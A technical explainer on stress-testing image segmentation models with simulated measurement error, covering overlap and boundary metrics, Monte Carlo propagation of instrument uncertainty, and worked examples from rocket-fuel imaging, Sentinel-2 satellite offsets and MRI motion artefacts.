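# Stress-testing learned image segmentation models with simulated measurement error

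## Segmentation models, their scores and the errors in their inputs

Image segmentation divides an image into regions by giving every pixel a class, such as liver or not liver, water or land, crack or sound metal. A segmenter is a trained model that does this, and a mask is the set of pixels it assigns to one object or class. Hospitals use masks to measure tumours and plan radiotherapy, and mapping agencies use them to track forests and floods. The instruments that produce these images record things slightly out of place, at slightly the wrong size, or distorted in some other way. Stress-testing a segmenter with simulated measurement error means deliberately adding errors to its input that the instrument could have made, and recording how the mask changes.

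### From image to mask

A segmenter takes in a grid of numbers. A grey-scale photograph has one number per pixel, a colour photograph three, and a satellite image perhaps a dozen. A CT scan, built from X-ray slices of the body, is a three-dimensional grid of cells called voxels. The segmenter outputs a matching grid with a score between 0 and 1 for each class at each pixel. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes segmentation as classification at the level of the pixel. Software compares each score with a threshold, such as 0.5, and the pixels above it form the mask. The mask doesn't distinguish a pixel that scored 0.51 from one that scored 0.99. A slight change in the input can therefore flip a long stretch of faint edge, where scores are close to the threshold, and leave the object's interior unchanged.

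A pixel's brightness is rarely enough to determine its class. The liver and spleen are similar shades of grey on a CT slice, and differ mainly in their position and surroundings. A network therefore has to use information from a wide area around each pixel. The usual way to do this is to shrink the image, but shrinking blurs the exact position of edges. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) addressed this problem in *U-Net* with a network in two halves, which they drew as the two arms of a U.

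The first half gathers context. At each level, it applies two rounds of small filters that compute each new value from a pixel and its eight neighbours. It then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the grid. The next level doubles the number of feature channels, which are the maps of the filters' outputs. After four such steps, each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16 block of original pixels, but its value depends on a wider area.

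The second half produces the mask. Each step doubles the width and height of the maps, halves the number of channels, and adds a copy of the maps from the same level of the first half. The copies restore fine detail lost in the shrinking, and two more rounds of filters combine that detail with context. A last layer turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score per class.

Two features of this design matter when the input contains errors. First, pixels near the border of an image lack complete surroundings, so Ronneberger and his co-authors filled in the missing area by mirroring the image. If a badly aimed scan pushes an organ to the edge of the frame, part of its mask then depends on mirrored tissue. Second, the network's calculations take no account of physical distance, so a filter three pixels wide works the same way whatever distance those pixels span in the patient or on the ground.

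Promptable models take an image and a prompt that indicates which object to outline. *Segment Anything* (2023) defined their task as returning a valid mask for any prompt, which can be a set of points, a rough box or mask, or text. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) extended this family of models to prompts that name or show a kind of object, such as a short noun phrase or a box around one example. The model then returns a mask for every matching object in the image.

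### Scoring the mask

To score a mask one needs a reference mask, which in most fields an expert has drawn by hand. The two common scores of overlap count pixels. If A is the predicted mask and B the reference, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the number of pixels in A, A ∩ B holds the pixels that the two masks share, and A ∪ B holds every pixel that belongs to at least one of them. IoU is short for intersection over union. Both scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks.

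If a reference mask is a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the prediction is the same square shifted two pixels to the right, the masks share 80 pixels and together cover 120. IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and Dice is 160/200, or 0.80. Each score can be calculated from the other, since Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). For this reason, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, see no point in reporting both.

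The same two-pixel shift lowers Dice to 0.98 for a square 100 pixels wide and to 0.50 for one 4 pixels wide. How far a position error lowers Dice therefore depends partly on the object's size, so stress tests on objects of different sizes are hard to compare by Dice alone.

Overlap scores also do not capture shape. Reinke and her colleagues illustrate that two predictions can follow an edge quite differently and get exactly the same Dice score. Overlap scores also penalise missing pixels slightly more than the same number of extra ones. Against a reference of 100 pixels, a mask that contains all of it plus 20 extra pixels scores 0.91, and a mask that only misses 20 of its pixels scores 0.89. In radiotherapy, the extra pixels may mean healthy tissue in the beam and the missing ones untreated tumour, and the 0.02 gap between the scores does not reflect that difference.

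HD95, the 95th percentile of the Hausdorff distance, measures how far apart two boundaries are. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) defines it as the smallest distance such that at least 95% of each boundary lies within that distance of the other. A perfect prediction gives 0, and there is no upper limit. The plain Hausdorff distance is the single largest gap between the boundaries, so one stray pixel can determine it. Using the 95th percentile prevents this, but it also means that HD95 ignores any error, however large, along less than 5% of each boundary. For the displaced squares, HD95 is two pixels at every size.

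Published HD95 values are not always comparable, because tools calculate the metric differently. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2024) compared eleven open-source tools on the same pairs of masks, 80 from mammograms and 1,559 from head and neck scans. HD95 is defined as the larger of two percentiles, one for the distances in each direction. Three of the tools instead pool the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, and one averages the two directional values. The tools also use different rules for which pixels make up a boundary. For some pairs of masks, the results differed by more than 100 mm. A stress test compares a segmenter's mask before an error with its mask after it, so scoring both with the same tool avoids most of this problem, provided the tool is named.

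### What counts as an error in the input

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) defines measurement error as the "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value". If the reference is a calibrated standard, the error is a known number. More often the reference is the true value, which is unknown, so one can state only the measurement uncertainty, which is the range of errors that the measurement could plausibly contain. In a simulation, the error is known because the tester adds it.

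The vocabulary splits error into two components according to how they behave over repeated measurements. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, while random error varies unpredictably and people usually assume it averages to zero. A laboratory can correct a systematic error it knows about, but an unnoticed one is dangerous because it pushes every result the same way and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. Random errors largely cancel when someone averages, say, the measured width of a machined part over a hundred images, but they don't cancel in an overlap score. The square in the example above loses as many shared pixels by moving left as by moving right, so displacements that average to zero still lower the average Dice.

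Input errors, which occur when a trained model is given a new image, are easy to confuse with errors in the masks used for training. Only the mask errors change the model itself. In *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018) added controlled amounts of error to liver outlines on CT scans, trained three kinds of network on the altered masks and scored them against unaltered ones. When they randomly moved points on the outlines until the altered masks agreed with the originals at a Dice score of 0.85, the U-Net's score fell from 0.91 to 0.75. When they reached the same 0.85 by flipping voxels scattered over the whole image, its score stayed at 0.92. The location of the errors therefore mattered more than their amount. All the errors were random. They suspected that a network would learn an expert's consistent bias, but did not test this.

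The contrast between label errors and input errors is sharper for errors of position. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training masks of satellite and aerial images by offsetting them, coarsening them, loosening their outlines or leaving objects out, with each type of error tuned to the same loss of label quality. Random offsets did the least harm on all nine datasets in that comparison. This is likely because offsets in many directions partly cancel over thousands of training examples. Offsets can't average out this way when a trained model segments a single displaced image, so a result about offset labels is poor evidence about offset inputs.

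Reference masks contain errors too, since experts often disagree about where an object ends. These errors limit how small an effect a test can detect when it scores a model against those masks.

Three ordinary cases show what input errors look like.

If a patient lies on the scanner table tilted 5 degrees from the prescribed orientation, the scan contains a position error even though the scanner works perfectly. Tissue 100 mm from the axis of the tilt appears almost 9 mm from its expected place. The tilt is the same in every slice of that scan but different for the next patient, so the error is systematic across slices and random across patients. For a simple sideways shift, a segmentation model would ideally be shift equivariant, meaning that the mask moves exactly as far as the image and changes in no other way.

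A wrong pixel size in a file header is an error of scale. Software reads the pixel size in millimetres from the header, and if the entry is 5% too large in every direction, each length comes out 5% too long and each volume about 16% too big. Distance scores need the pixel size in physical units, as Podobnik and Vrtovec stress, while Dice and IoU only count pixels, so a wrong header can distort HD95 without changing Dice. If the software also resamples every image to a common pixel size before segmentation, the network receives an image in which the organ is too large or too small. JCGM's vocabulary warns against confusing measurement error with a mistake, and a mistyped header is arguably a mistake, but the input is off by the same amount whichever term is used.

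When someone draws a loose box around the object they want outlined, the measurement error comes from the person and is called a prompt error. In *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 people, half of them on phones, drew boxes around objects in 500 images. Their boxes differed from the tightest box that would fit, more so on phones, and the quality of the resulting masks varied considerably from person to person for the same object and model. These models are supposed to accept a rough box, but according to the paper, their developers mostly train and test them with the tight box and a little random jitter, which is not how people draw.

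In each of these cases, a small enough error does no harm and a large enough one ruins the mask. The question is how far the input can be wrong, in ways its instrument makes likely, before the outline is no longer fit for its use. Answering it requires an error model, which consists of a distribution over plausible errors and a rule for how each one changes the input. It also requires a limit on the error in the outline, which must be set by whoever relies on it. An edge 2 mm out of place may be too much for a radiotherapy target next to the spinal cord, but a surveyor mapping flooded fields from satellite images could not see it.

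## Turning an instrument's uncertainty into a simulated error

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a standard method for finding how uncertain inputs affect the result of a calculation. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an edition by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) of a guide known as JCGM 101, describes the method. Metrologists use it for quantities such as mass and voltage, but it works for any calculation that a computer can repeat, including running a segmenter.

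### The Monte Carlo method

The guide has three stages, which are formulation, propagation and summarizing. For a segmenter they come down to six steps:

1. List what could be wrong with the recorded image, such as the lens, the aim, the distance or the placement of the object.
2. Give each error a distribution, using calibration data, repeated measurements or geometry.
3. Write the rule by which an error of a given size changes the image.
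4. Draw one value from each distribution and alter the image accordingly.
5. Run the trained segmenter on the altered image and record a number that describes the mask.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, then report the mean of the recorded numbers, their standard deviation and an interval that holds, say, 95% of them.

The first three steps produce the error model and require knowledge of the instrument. The remaining steps are computational, and more draws will not correct a mistake in the error model. The segmenter stays fixed throughout, unlike in data augmentation, which changes the images used to train it.

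In the guide's notation, X = (X₁, …, X_N) stands for the input errors and Y for the recorded number. The function f covers everything in between: the rules that alter the image, the segmenter, and the calculation that turns the mask into a number. If g_X is the joint probability density of the errors, the density of the output is

g_Y(η) = ∫ … ∫ g_X(ξ) δ(η − f(ξ)) dξ_N … dξ₁

Here ξ is one possible set of errors and η is one possible result. The Dirac delta δ is zero unless f(ξ) equals η, so the integral adds up the probability of every set of errors that leads to η. Nobody can solve this integral by hand for a network with half a million weights, so the Monte Carlo method (steps 4 to 6) approximates it by counting. If Dice falls below 0.9 in 30 of 1,000 draws, the probability of a Dice score below 0.9 is about 3%.

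Y has to be a quantity, but a mask is a set of class decisions. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) notes that the metrologists' guides apply in principle to any trained model that predicts a quantity, but do not address classification. The tester therefore has to choose a number that describes the mask, such as its area, the position of one edge in millimetres, or the Dice score between the masks before and after the error is added. This choice can determine the result. For example, if a segmenter is perfectly shift equivariant, displacing the image moves the mask's edge by the full displacement but leaves its area unchanged.

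The guide also requires f to be continuous near the best estimates of the inputs. The area of a large object is close enough to continuous, since it changes by a few pixels at a time. But a small error can also make a segmenter miss an object, and the results then form two clusters, one near the normal area and one at zero. Their mean is an area that the segmenter never produces, so it is better to report the share of draws in each cluster.

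For step 2, JCGM 101 specifies which distribution to use for common kinds of knowledge about a quantity. If someone knows only a lower and an upper limit, every value between them is treated as equally likely, and the standard deviation of this uniform distribution is its width divided by √12. If someone has a best estimate and its standard uncertainty, the distribution is Gaussian. For a short series of repeated readings, it is a t-distribution, which has heavier tails because a few readings give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the error swings steadily back and forth, as when a machine vibrates under a camera, the distribution is U-shaped, because a swinging object spends most of its time near the ends of its path.

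According to the guide, a million draws will often give the length of a 95% interval correctly to one or two significant digits. At 0.05 seconds per run, running a segmenter a million times on one image takes 14 hours. For slow models the guide accepts 50 or 100 draws, provided one treats the output as Gaussian and uses the draws only to estimate its mean and standard deviation. *Polarized Target Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Measurements with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) drew 500 versions of a spectrum from an error distribution and passed each through the same trained network. The paper made the errors in this example large on purpose, so that their effect would be visible in a plot. It notes that the resulting band of outputs holds only for that network and that error model.

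### A worked case: burning rocket fuel

A hybrid rocket burns solid fuel in a stream of oxidizer, and its designers need to know how fast the fuel's surface recedes. To measure this, Georgalis, Retfalvi and colleagues burned slabs of paraffin wax about 8 cm long in a glass-sided chamber and filmed them at 1,000 frames per second (*Combined Data and Deep Learning Model Uncertainties*, 2022). A U-Net marked the wax in each frame. Software then calculated the rate in millimetres per second from how far the top edge of the mask fell between frames. The team trained the network on 179 frames from one burn and measured the rate in another, which had a stronger flow of oxygen.

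One source of error was the person who placed the wax. If the slab is not square to the camera, its length looks wrong. For a slab of true length y at a tilt of γ, the paper gives the apparent length as

y_m = y (cos γ + tan β sin γ)

where β is the angle between the camera's axis and its line of sight to the end of the slab. The formula fits a slab that pivots about one end. The other end then reaches only y cos γ sideways, which shortens the slab, and it also moves y sin γ towards the camera or away from it. Because the camera sees that end along a slanting line, the movement in depth looks like a further sideways movement of y sin γ tan β.

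With a slab of 8.069 cm at a distance of 37.46 cm, tan β is half the length divided by the distance, or 0.1077. The team assumed that anyone would notice a tilt of more than 5 degrees and correct it. The relative error in length is cos γ + tan β sin γ − 1, which gives

- at +5 degrees: 0.99619 + 0.1077 × 0.08716 − 1 = +0.558%
- at −5 degrees: 0.99619 − 0.1077 × 0.08716 − 1 = −1.319%

The limits are unequal because the cosine term shortens the slab whichever way it tilts, while the other term changes sign with the direction of tilt. The limits also depend on the pivot. If the slab turned about its middle, one end would move closer as the other moved away, and a 5-degree tilt in either direction would shorten it by about 0.37%.

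The team then gave every length error between −1.319% and +0.558% the same probability, since it knew nothing more. But the unknown quantity was the tilt, and a uniform distribution of tilts does not produce a uniform distribution of length errors. If tilts in both directions are equally likely, half of them lengthen the slab and the average error is −0.13%. Under the paper's distribution, only 30% of draws lengthen it and the average is −0.38%. Drawing the tilt and calculating the length from it would have been safer.

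To apply the error to a frame, Georgalis and colleagues removed or duplicated a thin vertical strip in the middle, so that the right-hand end of the wax moved by the required distance. Frames are 512 pixels wide, so the shift is never more than 7 pixels. The edit changes the length of the wax but hardly affects its height, which the burning rate depends on. A real 5-degree tilt towards the camera would bring one end 0.7 cm closer, making the wax there look about 1.9% taller and seem to burn down 1.9% faster. The simulation omits this effect, so it probably understates how much a misplaced slab changes the measured rate.

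The lens was another source of error. The team photographed a checkerboard from ten angles, fitted a mathematical model of the camera to the pictures, and measured how far each point of the pattern lay from its predicted position. Points that were more than one pixel off made up between 0.133% and 0.7% of the image. For each simulated frame, the team drew a percentage from this range and set each pixel to zero independently with that probability. A frame has 512 × 64 = 32,768 pixels, so between about 44 and 229 of them turned black.

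Blackening scattered pixels is a poor model of lens distortion. A lens displaces neighbouring points by almost the same amount, so a straight edge bends but stays unbroken. Scattered black pixels resemble a faulty sensor and leave every edge where it was. The paper's reason for blackening them is that a point more than one pixel off no longer fills its own cell in the network's input. But given the paper's focal length, the slab spans about 945 camera pixels and has to fit into an input frame 512 pixels wide, so an error of one camera pixel moves a point only about half a pixel in the input.

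A better simulation could use the existing calibration, which gave two coefficients (4.30 ± 0.24 and 28.74 ± 13.40) for how strongly the lens displaces a point as its distance from the centre grows. A tester could correct the frames with the best estimates, draw new coefficients according to their uncertainties, and warp every frame of a burn with the same draw.

The paper's seven case studies combine these two input errors with uncertainty about the hand-traced masks used in training. The team had no measurements of its own for the mask uncertainty, so it borrowed a range of 0.56% to 0.83% from work on handwritten digits and multiple sclerosis scans. Each case used 10,000 draws on three frames, with low, medium and high saturation. The output was the network's uncertainty near the edge of the wax. To calculate it, the team ran the U-Net 20 times with some units randomly switched off, averaged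 the scores at each pixel, and computed the entropy of the average. Entropy is zero for an average score of 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5.

Black pixels alone added a little variation in the frames with low and medium saturation. In the highly saturated frame, they changed the shape of the distribution because those inside the bright wax created new patches of uncertainty, while those in the background made no difference. Placement error alone also added some variation but left the overall pattern intact. When both errors were included, the placement error appeared to cancel part of the variation from the black pixels, which the paper attributes to the removal and duplication of strips. Uncertainty about the traced masks shifted the distribution towards higher values in every case that included it, which was certain to happen because the team added this term to the network's uncertainty. The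 case with all three showed a mixture of these effects.

The burning rate is a closer measure of how far the network's mask moved than these cases, which show only how uncertain the network became. With both input errors, the average rate over many simulated burns was 0.760 mm per second. When the team also enlarged and shrank the masks according to the uncertainty maps and included the resulting rates, the average fell to 0.740 mm per second. Most of this fall comes from the tracking software, which does not let the wax grow during a burn and so discards part of the effect of enlarging the masks. Both averages include the input errors, so comparing them doesn't show how much those errors contributed.

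### Errors that an edited image cannot reproduce

Tilting a camera above a city reveals walls that were hidden before and hides the ground behind them. Cutting or warping an existing photograph cannot add those walls. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, avoided this problem by working from a three-dimensional model of Berlin. Their SegmentationUQ dataset contains 10,000 computer-generated aerial images, each with an exact mask of the buildings, and many versions of each image with simulated errors. To simulate an error in the camera's angle, the software renders the scene again from the new angle.

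If the view is 8 degrees off vertical, the roof of a 20-metre building appears 2.8 m away from its base, or about 9 pixels at the dataset's resolution of 0.3 m. At 1 degree, the offset is about one pixel. The roof of a single-storey shed hardly shifts at either angle, so a single viewing angle produces different errors for different buildings in the same image.

Wang and colleagues drew camera angles from Gaussians with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees. They also simulated two kinds of pixel noise at four levels each: Gaussian noise, like that from electronics, and Poisson noise, like that in weak light. With 50 samples per setting, the dataset has 6 million images. The levels are a convenient series, not values from the calibration of any aircraft or satellite. Users can therefore test how a segmenter responds to a given error, but they still have to find out how likely that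 error is.

The team built the dataset to test methods that estimate a network's uncertainty, so it needed a reference value to compare the estimates with. It trained a U-Net on clean images and gave it the 50 altered versions of a scene. At each pixel, the team took the mean and variance of the network's raw scores, drew many new scores from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, converted them to probabilities, and calculated the entropy of their distribution. The reference for the scene is the average entropy over all pixels. A Bayesian network, which predicts its own uncertainty, came closer to this reference for all three types of error than test-time augmentation, which runs a network on several altered copies of an image.

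This reference may depend on the network used to compute it, even though the team believes that training on plenty of clean data leaves little uncertainty in the network itself. Another network trained on the same data could respond differently to noise that neither has seen, and would then give a different reference. The averaging also hides where and how the masks change. An edge that moves as a whole from one version to the next can have the same average entropy as one that stays in place but becomes ragged.

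In magnetic resonance imaging, even a new rendering may not be enough, because a fast scan records only part of the data needed for an image, and many different images fit that data. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) replaces the hand-written rule with a network trained to generate such images. The network produced 20 plausible images for each scan, a fixed segmenter outlined the anatomy in each, and the spread of the 20 resulting volumes served as the uncertainty of the measurement. The error model is therefore a trained network, and if its images vary too little, the volumes will too.

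### A published distribution for satellite offsets

Sometimes the operator of an instrument has already measured its errors. Sentinel-2 is a European satellite mission that photographs the same land every few days, and software aligns the images so that each pixel always covers the same ground. The alignment, or co-registration, is imperfect. Sebastianelli, Puglisi and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal SAR-Optical Data Fusion for Cloud Removal via a Deep Hierarchical Model*, reproduce statistics on the remaining misregistration for the mission's first two satellites:

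| Offset | Share of Sentinel-2A products | Share of Sentinel-2B products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 pixels | 58% | 47% |
| 0.5 to 1 pixel | 35% | 41% |
| 1 to 1.5 pixels | 6% | 11% |
| more than 1.5 pixels | 1% | 1% |

A tester can use these figures with little change. For each draw, the program picks a row with probability equal to its share, picks a random distance within that row and a random direction, and shifts the whole image accordingly. The average shift is about half a pixel, or 5 m on the ground in the sharpest bands. The shift exceeds one pixel in 7% of draws for Sentinel-2A and 12% for Sentinel-2B.

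The last row has no upper limit, so the tester has to choose one. *Self-Calibrating Dense Displacement Fields for Reliable Co-Registration of Large Optical Satellite Imagery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites offsets of up to 2.8 pixels between Sentinel-2 images from different orbits, which is a reasonable limit. A small random sample can also miss this row entirely. With 50 draws, there is a 60% chance that none exceeds 1.5 pixels. The tester can avoid this by running a fixed number of draws for every row and weighting the results by the shares in the table.

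The figures describe offsets between images from different dates, so they are more relevant to a segmenter that compares or stacks several dates than to one that works from a single image. They also do not apply to other pairs of instruments. Sun and colleagues report that Landsat-8 and Sentinel-2 images were at one time misaligned by up to 38 m. ESA's *Sentinel 2 L1C Data Quality Report* treats the position errors of refined and unrefined products separately, so a tester needs to know which kind the segmenter will receive.

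Shifting the whole image is also a simplification. Sun and colleagues stress that real pairs of images differ in viewing angle and contain seams between joined pictures, so no single shift aligns them. The error can point in opposite directions on either side of a seam.

### Errors that many pixels share

If a tester drew a separate offset for each pixel from the Sentinel-2 table, neighbouring pixels would shift in different directions. The image would turn grainy, but on average the fields and rivers would stay where they were. The test would add noise that the satellite never produces and omit the displacement that it does, so it could be too hard in one respect and too easy in another.

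The arithmetic is simple. Let the error at pixel i be b + dᵢ, where b is the same for all pixels and dᵢ is different for each. If their variances are σ_b² and σ_d², the average error over n pixels has the variance

σ_b² + σ_d² / n

The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first stays. *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) uses this structure to define systematic error. Suppose a shoreline crosses 1,000 pixels, each 10 m wide, and its position error in each pixel has a standard deviation of one pixel. The shoreline's average position is then uncertain by 10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.3 m if the errors are independent between pixels, and by 10 m if all the pixels share the same error.

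The astronomical file format described in *Representations of world coordinates in FITS* has separate entries for the random and systematic errors of a position. Its example is a radio telescope image in which positions are accurate to a fraction of an arcsecond relative to each other, but the whole image may be 5 to 10 arcseconds out of place. Simulating that image properly requires drawing one large shift for the whole image and a tiny one for each position.

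In general, the tester should draw an error once for everything that shares it. Sensor noise needs a new draw for every pixel, and a satellite's pointing error needs a new one for every image. The tilt of a wax slab stays the same for a whole burn, and Georgalis and colleagues apply one placement draw to all the frames of a simulated burn. Errors in lens coefficients stay the same until the camera or its settings change. Some errors affect many images and then disappear. ESA's *Sentinel 2 L1C Data Quality Report December 2020* (2020) lists position errors caused by a GPS anomaly and others that followed an orbit manoeuvre. If such a fault displaces a thousand images by the same amount, those images share a single draw of that error.

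JCGM 101 calls for a joint distribution when inputs depend on each other, but it also suggests a way to avoid writing one. The tester can often express the dependent errors in terms of more basic quantities that are independent. For example, the pixel displacements caused by a tilted camera have a complicated joint distribution, but they all follow from one angle. If the tester draws that angle at random and computes the displacements from it, they are correctly related to each other.

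Where an error varies gradually across an image, as it can over uneven terrain, one can draw random displacements at widely spaced points and interpolate between them. The spacing is then part of the error model, so it also needs supporting evidence.

The segmenter's own mistakes are correlated too. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) explains that a network that reads 256 by 256 pixel patches uses much the same surroundings for neighbouring pixels, so it tends to misclassify them together. Treating pixel errors as independent when adding up a forest's mapped area will therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty of the total, even with a perfect error model for the input. The Monte Carlo method avoids this underestimate for input errors if the tester calculates the total area separately for each draw and measures the spread of the totals.

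### Calculating the output without sampling

For simple formulas, metrologists often skip the sampling. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, gives the usual approximation for independent inputs,

u²(Y) ≈ Σ (∂f/∂Xᵢ)² u²(Xᵢ)

where u is the standard uncertainty of each quantity. The derivative ∂f/∂Xᵢ measures how much the result changes for a small change in one input. With a mask this breaks down. The number of pixels in a mask stays constant until some pixel's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. One can apply it to the scores before the threshold, but only for errors so small that the scores change in proportion to them.

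Exact results exist for very small networks. In *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, Thompson and McCrory (2026) derive the mean and variance of the output of a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. The difficulty lies in the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is

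σ φ(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative probability. For μ = 0 this is about 0.4σ, whereas a ReLU that receives the mean input itself returns zero. Even in this tiny case, the output for the average input differs from the average output, so a segmenter's result on an unaltered image need not be the average of its results on images with errors.

Thompson and McCrory tested their formulas on a network with 12 hidden units that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from two inputs. As they increased the number of Monte Carlo draws from a thousand to a million, the difference between the sampled and calculated results shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, as expected if both methods are correct. The formulas are therefore useful for checking sampling software on a case with a known answer. They do not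 extend to a U-Net, because they require Gaussian inputs to each layer and the outputs of the first ReLU layer are no longer Gaussian. Position errors violate this requirement at the input, because shifting an image does not add Gaussian noise to its pixels.

Propagating uncertainty through deeper networks requires approximations. Daruna, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs*, compared several on image classification networks, using Monte Carlo sampling as the reference. In one test, they blurred strongly corrupted images of handwritten digits so that the noise became correlated between neighbouring pixels. This raised the discrepancy of an older method, the extended Kalman filter, from 0.005 to 0.066, but lowered that of their own method from 0.004 to 0.002. Correlation can therefore affect the accuracy of the propagation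 as well as that of the error model, so an approximation that works for independent noise needs to be checked again when the noise is correlated.

A plain shift has only two unknowns, one horizontal and one vertical, so a tester can run the segmenter on a grid of shifts instead of drawing shifts at random or approximating the network. A grid from −2.8 to +2.8 pixels in each direction, in steps of 0.4, contains 15 × 15 = 225 shifts, which the segmenter can process in seconds. Weighting each result by the probability of its shift gives the output distribution. If a better estimate of the offsets becomes available, the tester only has to change the weights.

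## How simulated measurement error differs from augmentation, corruption benchmarks and attacks

The same two-pixel shift of an image to the right can serve four different practices, and what one can learn from the shifted image depends on the practice. A developer who applies the shift to training images is doing data augmentation. A corruption benchmark might include it as the second of five severity levels. An attacker uses it if no other shift does more harm to the mask. A tester who drew it from a satellite's measured offsets, as in the Sentinel-2 example, is simulating measurement error.

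### Four questions that separate the practices

| Practice | What fixes the size of the change? | Training or testing? | Does the reference mask move with the image? | Sampled or searched for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Whatever improves learning | Training | Yes, if the change moves the object | Sampled |
| Common corruptions | A fixed series of severity levels | Testing | Rarely, since most corruptions leave objects in place | Neither: the benchmark runs every level |
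| Adversarial perturbation | A limit that the attacker or tester chooses | Testing, sometimes training | Usually not | Searched for |
| Simulated measurement error | The instrument's uncertainty | Testing | Depends on the use of the outline | Sampled |

The size of the change and the way of choosing it determine what a score means. Let S(e) be the Dice score after an error of size e, and p(e) the probability density of that error for a given instrument. A test with simulated measurement error estimates the average

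∫ S(e) p(e) de

A corruption benchmark with five levels reports the average (S(e₁) + … + S(e₅)) / 5, and an attack searches for the lowest S(e) within its limit. Augmentation has no such formula because it changes the network, and therefore changes S.

Suppose a segmenter scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20 after shifts of one to five pixels. The benchmark average is 0.69 and the worst case is 0.20. If the instrument shifts 80% of its images by one pixel, 15% by two and 5% by three, the expected score is about 0.94. Someone who processes thousands of images a day needs the expected score, while someone who can't tolerate a single bad failure needs the worst case. Researchers can use the benchmark average to compare networks, but it doesn't estimate how well a network will perform on any particular instrument.

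Attacks usually have far more freedom than this example suggests. A shift has two unknowns, whereas an attacker who can alter every pixel of a 512-by-512 grey image has 262,144. The search can therefore find faint patterns that no camera would produce. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, left attacks out of their tests for this reason, calling them "typically not realistic". But a tester can restrict the search to plausible errors, such as the boxes people might draw around an object, so that the worst case it finds could actually happen.

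It is harder to decide whether the reference mask should move when simulating measurement error than in the other practices. Suppose the 10-pixel square from earlier is displaced by two pixels and a segmenter follows it perfectly. Dice is 1 if the reference moves with the image, because the segmenter has added no error of its own, but 0.80 if the reference stays at the object's true position, because the outline is now in the wrong place. A surveyor who lays the outline over a property map needs the fixed reference, while a doctor who only wants to know how large a tumour is can use the moving one.

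### Why the physics matters

An MRI scanner records how strongly the signal from the body varies at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes at low frequencies to fine detail at high ones. A Fourier transform turns this table of frequencies, called k-space, into an image. Filling the table can take minutes. If the patient's head moves during that time, the scanner records some rows with the head in one position and others with it in another. Every pixel depends on every row, so the mismatch affects the whole image.

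A simple case shows what happens. Suppose the head rocks between two positions, which on their own would give the images A and B, and the scanner records the even rows in one position and the odd rows in the other. The resulting image is

(A + B)/2 + a copy of (A − B)/2 displaced by half the image

The first term is a double exposure, which looks much like blur. In the second term, A − B is close to zero inside uniform tissue and large at edges, so the term adds a faint copy of the head's edges in the wrong place. Radiologists call this a ghost. In an image 256 pixels high, the ghost lies 128 pixels from the real edges.

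Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This softens an edge without moving it, and produces nothing like the ghost. A segmenter could therefore tolerate heavy blur and still be misled by a ghost far from the true boundary.

Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2019), in *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts*, simulated head motion by imitating the scanner:

1. Draw a random series of head movements and the time of each during the scan, with small movements more common than large ones.
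2. Remove the average movement from the series, so that the head stays roughly where it was.
3. Rotate and shift a motion-free scan into each of the resulting positions.
4. Compute the k-space table for each position.
5. Assemble one table, taking from each position the part that the scanner would have recorded while the head was there.
6. Transform this table back into an image.

Making one altered scan took about 30 seconds. The effect of a movement depends on its timing as well as its size. According to Shaw and colleagues, movement while the scanner records low frequencies tends to cause ghosts, while movement during the high frequencies often causes ringing (ripples beside edges).

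Without the second step, the simulated head can drift partly out of the frame, and the original reference mask no longer fits. The average removed in that step gives more weight to positions that contribute more signal, so it depends mostly on the low frequencies, which largely determine where the head appears. Removing it also removes most of the position error that real motion could cause, so a tester who cares about position has to add a shift separately.

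Physics determines how an error changes the image, but not how large the simulated error should be. Shaw and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10 mm, and their method section cites no patient measurements to support these limits. Manso Jimeno, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated detection of motion artifacts in brain MR images using deep learning*, simulated motion similarly to train a network that detects it. They used movements of up to 1 degree and 1 mm for mild motion and of 3 to 4 degrees and 3 to 4 mm for severe motion, because these values made the two classes easiest to tell apart by eye. This is a sensible way to define classes, but it doesn't show how often patients move that much.

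The same physical simulation can be used in more than one of these practices. *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (2021) used Shaw's simulation as augmentation and added blur as a separate artefact by filtering out high frequencies. *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation* (2025) used the simulation for testing on 120 scans, raising a parameter that scales the size of the movements, from mild to severe. This is closer to a corruption benchmark than to simulated measurement error, because the severities have no probabilities attached.

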